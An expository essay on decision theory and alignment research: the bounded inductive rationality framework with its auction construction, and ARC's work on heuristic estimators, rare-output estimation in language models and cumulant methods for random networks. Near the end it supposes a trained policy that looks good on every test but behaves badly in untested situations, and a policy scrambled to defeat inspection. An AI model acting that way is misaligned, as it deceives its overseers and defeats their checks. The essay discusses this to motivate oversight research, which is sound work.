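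Another difficulty arises when the agent can learn an action's reward only by taking it. Suppose the prices wrongly imply that the new schedule would earn nothing. The agent then doesn't choose it, so a trader who bets against those prices can never win, and the mistake can last forever. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, cite this problem, which Garrabrant had pointed out, as a reason not to build a theory of choice directly on logical induction. Occasional random actions would settle such bets, but Oesterheld et al. don't want a theory of rationality to require randomness. Their theory requires the agent to test claims of high reward.

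### Hypotheses that must keep their promises

In each round $t$, the agent chooses an option from a finite set, states an estimate $\alpha^e_t$ of the reward, and then receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis $h$ specifies an option (its recommendation) and a reward $h^e_t$ (its promise) for every round. The theory doesn't define what reward the agent would have received from the options it didn't choose.

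Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, for a set of hypotheses if it satisfies two conditions:

1. *No overestimation.* In the limit, the average of $\alpha^e_t - r_t$ over all rounds so far is at most 0.
2. *Coverage.* The agent rejects $h$ in a round if $h$ promises more than the agent's own estimate. If the agent rejects $h$ infinitely often, it must have a set $M$ of test rounds, in which it chose the option that $h$ recommended, and the record

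$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} \bigl(r_t - h^e_t\bigr)$$

must go to minus infinity as $T$ runs through the rounds in which the agent rejects $h$.

An agent could satisfy the first condition by always estimating 0, but it would then reject every hypothesis that promises a positive reward, including those whose promised reward is achieved. Always estimating 1 would avoid all rejections, but the agent would overestimate unless it earned 1 on average.

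The paper informally describes the agent as testing every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often. The formal definition is somewhat weaker, requiring infinitely many tests only of hypotheses whose promised rewards keep exceeding what the agent expects.

The main example is a lottery based on π. In round $t$, the agent can take a sure payment of $x_t$ or a ticket that pays the $2^t$-th binary digit of π. Each digit is a fixed mathematical fact, but the digits soon take too long to calculate. We assume that no program as fast as the agent can distinguish them from fair coin tosses. The table shows how three hypotheses constrain the agent.

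| Recommendation | Promise | Average change in the record per test | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sure payment | $x_t$ | 0 | Estimate at least $x_t$ in all but finitely many rounds |
| The ticket | 0.49 | +0.01 | Estimate at least 0.49 in all but finitely many rounds |
| The ticket | 0.90 | −0.40 | Keep testing the hypothesis for as long as it keeps rejecting it |

Covering hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on forces the agent to estimate at least the larger of 1/2 and $x_t$ in the limit. Because it must not overestimate, it also has to earn that much on average. So in all but a vanishing share of rounds, it must buy the ticket when $x_t$ is below 1/2 and take the payment when $x_t$ is above 1/2. If the payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent's average approaches 0.55, compared with 0.5 for always buying the ticket and 0.45 for never buying it.

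Two theorems generalise the example. If an efficient program can identify an option in each round with a guaranteed reward of at least $L_t$, a BRIA's average reward is eventually at least the average of $L_t$. If the option's reward is instead unpredictable to programs as fast as the agent, but an efficient program can calculate its mean $\mu_t$, the BRIA's average reward is eventually at least the average of $\mu_t$.

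The promises are essential because a bad policy could look better than a good one if the agent compared them only by their average reward when tested. This could happen if the agent tested the good policy mostly in rounds where every option had a low reward, and the bad one mostly in rounds with high-reward options. A promise can change with the options on offer, so the agent can use the record of its tests to check whether a hypothesis earned as much as it promised in those rounds.

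The theory also handles a choice that ordinary decision theory cannot. One option pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this decision, and 0 otherwise. No agent can always know what each option would pay and always take the better one, because that would lead to a contradiction. A BRIA learns to take the 1/2, because that option always pays what the hypothesis recommending it predicts.

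### An auction that makes tests rarer

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA with an auction. In every round, each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its whole balance, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the bid as its reward estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance, for example $1/(t\,i^2)$ in round $t$ for the $i$-th hypothesis. The allowances shrink fast enough that they hardly distort the agent's estimates, but each hypothesis's total allowance still grows without limit, so a bankrupt hypothesis eventually gets another chance to win.

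Suppose the auction has two bidders. The first promises a reward of 0.9 for an option that always gives 0, and the second promises 0.5 and always delivers it. After a few rounds, the first has to bid more than 0.5 to win, and it loses the whole bid each time it wins. Its total allowance is about 14.4 after a million rounds and 21.3 after a billion. The agent therefore tests the false promise fewer than 30 times in the first million rounds and fewer than 45 times in the first billion.

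The agent needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses. If every hypothesis takes at most on the order of $g(t)$ steps, the auction can run in $g(t)\,q(t)$ steps, where $q$ can grow arbitrarily slowly. Some extra time is unavoidable. If the agent ran in the same time as the hypotheses it covers, one of them could calculate the agent's choice and always recommend a different option while promising the maximum reward, so the agent would never test that hypothesis.

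Reasoning can influence a BRIA through its hypotheses, which may use a model or a proof to choose their recommendations and promises. But a proof doesn't exempt the agent from testing what a hypothesis recommends. Suppose the agent can prove from true premises that a temperature of 2,000 degrees would wreck the plant. If a hypothesis recommends that temperature infinitely often and always promises more than the agent's estimate, the agent must still try it infinitely often, though the intervals between tries may keep growing.

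This requirement is tolerable in the theory because the agent considers only the reward of the current round. In a plant with traps, however, a choice can also affect later rounds. Even very rare tests of a fatal action will eventually be fatal, as in Cohen and colleagues' theorem about agents that try everything.

### Estimating an average from structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, wants to estimate how a program behaves on average without relying on trials or a full proof. If a program takes random bits as input, runs a policy in a model and returns the total reward, its average output is the policy's expected reward in that model.

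Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) introduced the basic idea in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. A heuristic estimator treats two quantities as independent until someone gives it an argument that they are connected, then revises its estimate. New information can overturn a heuristic argument but not a valid proof. The paper leaves open whether any estimator can accept all the intuitively sound arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones.

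The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example that we can apply to the plant. A disaster happens only if three safety systems fail in the same run, and each fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the probability of a disaster is $10^{-18}$. Measuring it directly would take about $10^{18}$ simulated runs, but roughly three million are enough to crudely estimate each system's failure rate.

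Now suppose an engineer points out that all three systems share a power supply, which fails once in ten million runs and disables all three. The estimate rises to about $10^{-7}$, a hundred billion times higher. The first estimate was reasonable given what the agent had considered, but it was badly wrong.

The same approach works for neural networks. Take two independent inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ with mean 0 and variance 1, both normally distributed, and two neurons that output

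$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 0.8x_1 - 0.6x_2)$$

Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ have an average output of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. The average of $z = h_1 - 0.5h_2$ is therefore exactly half that, about 0.199, and no sampling is needed.

With another layer, the calculation is no longer exact. Suppose the network's output is $\max(0, z)$. If $z$ were normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average output would be

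$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\phi(\mu/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. With $\mu = 0.199$ and $\sigma = 0.653$, this gives 0.372. But $z$ isn't normally distributed, and the true average is 0.323. About 120 random inputs would typically give an estimate as good as this one, so on such a small network sampling is hard to beat.

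### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that structural methods can always do at least as well as sampling. In its matching sampling principle, a network $M$ has two inputs, a context $c$ and a random input $x$. An estimator $G$ receives the network's weights, the context and a short explanation of the network's structure. It may use about as much time as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and must satisfy

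$$\mathbb{E}_c\Bigl[\bigl(G - \mathbb{E}_x[M(c,x)]\bigr)^2\Bigr] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_x[M(c,x)]\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the average squared error of $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples. The contexts prevent the explanation from simply stating the answer.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hasn't fully defined. Roughly, it may not assume that inputs it hasn't examined behave like those it has. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this with a function that is +1 for whole numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. Suppose we want its average up to $2^{30}$, and among 1,000 numbers we find 520 with +1 and 480 with −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 0.04. A mechanistic estimator that treats the values as independent with mean zero adds up only those it has checked and divides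 by $2^{30}$, which gives $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004. The Riemann hypothesis supports presuming independence here, because it implies that the average is about as small as independence would make it.

### Experiments on rare outputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), an earlier ARC paper, tested how well such methods estimate the probabilities of rare events in three small language models, with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated the probability that a given token (a word or piece of a word) would be a model's top prediction for random text from one of eight distributions. The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured on 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so naive sampling would usually find no input that produced the token.

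Some of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that produced the token and then reweighting the results. Others extrapolated from the model's internal activations. The main extrapolation method recorded the activations just before the output for random inputs and split each input's activations into two uncorrelated parts. It then treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

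Both approaches beat naive sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation. Wu and Hilton still considered extrapolation worth pursuing, because importance sampling fails if the search can't find an input that causes the event.

The comparison used a formula fitted to the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates. This is a weakness because, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, nobody would have those probabilities in real use. They also found that treating the two parts as independent mainly led to overestimates of rare events. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, and language models have occasional extreme activations.

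Their alternative approaches the rare event in stages. If one in ten activations passes the first of nine thresholds, and one in ten of those that pass each threshold also passes the next, the event has a probability of one in a billion, but no stage has to find anything rarer than one in ten. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate. The staged method can also be biased, because it samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, which may be wrong in the rare region that matters.

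### Beating sampling on random networks

After the language-model experiments, ARC turned to simpler problems where it could prove results. In 2025, it reported structural methods that compete with sampling at estimating properties of several random mathematical objects, including the volume of the intersection of random half-spaces and the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula.

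Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extended this to networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method works through the network layer by layer, as in the small example above, but describes the activations in more detail by tracking their cumulants. These are the means, the covariances and higher-order statistics that measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. If the method tracks cumulants up to order $K$ in a network with $n$ neurons per layer, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$.

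Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to only $n/\varepsilon^2$ if the number of layers is fixed, the neurons apply polynomial functions, and the required mean squared error is on the order of $1/n^2$ or smaller.

In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the method was around 1,000 times better than sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better for four. With eight layers, it began to do worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to order four. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on overhead.

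The advantage also extended to rare events. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. With that budget, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about one in 5,700. The structural method had a relative error of under 30% at probabilities 100 times below that threshold, or about one in 570,000, and outperformed all the alternatives down to nearly 10,000 times below it.

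The result doesn't yet apply to a trained policy, whose weights are far from random. When Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because its guarantees no longer held once training had changed the weights. The method also requires a formula for the distribution of inputs. Even so, they conjecture that one could estimate how often one chess network beats another, and so the expected reward of an untested policy, by reasoning from the rules and the networks' strategies without having them play.

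### Can an estimate without a proof be trusted?

Unlike these methods, sampling has a known limit on its error whatever the network's structure. If 65,536 random inputs never produce an output, the agent can be 95% confident that the output's probability is below about one in 22,000. A structural estimate might be one in a billion, but it has no such confidence level. If the estimator has missed a connection like the shared power supply, the estimate may be wrong by any factor, and making the same calculation more precise won't reveal the mistake.

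ARC accepts that such an estimate can perform terribly, but says that a large error always has a reason, so a further argument must exist that would correct the estimate. The power supply fits this description, but that further argument is only useful if somebody finds it in time. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding explanations for neural networks is practical.

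Another reply is to add a requirement on the estimator. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that its estimates for a certain kind of network will usually be too high, it should already have lowered them. This would remove the biases that the estimator can recognise, but it had no information showing that its figure of $10^{-18}$ was too low until the engineer spoke.

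The objection has a better answer for random networks, because Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove a limit on the average error over all choices of weights. But the error can still be large for unusual weights, and training may produce such weights. For example, a policy trained to look good on every test might behave badly only in situations the tests leave out.

In the worst case, even a complete copy of the weights may not help. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what they could learn by running it. If someone scrambled a policy this way, a structural method would find no structure it could use. ARC therefore plans to follow a network throughout its training and record each piece of structure as it forms, which isn't possible when the policy is already trained.
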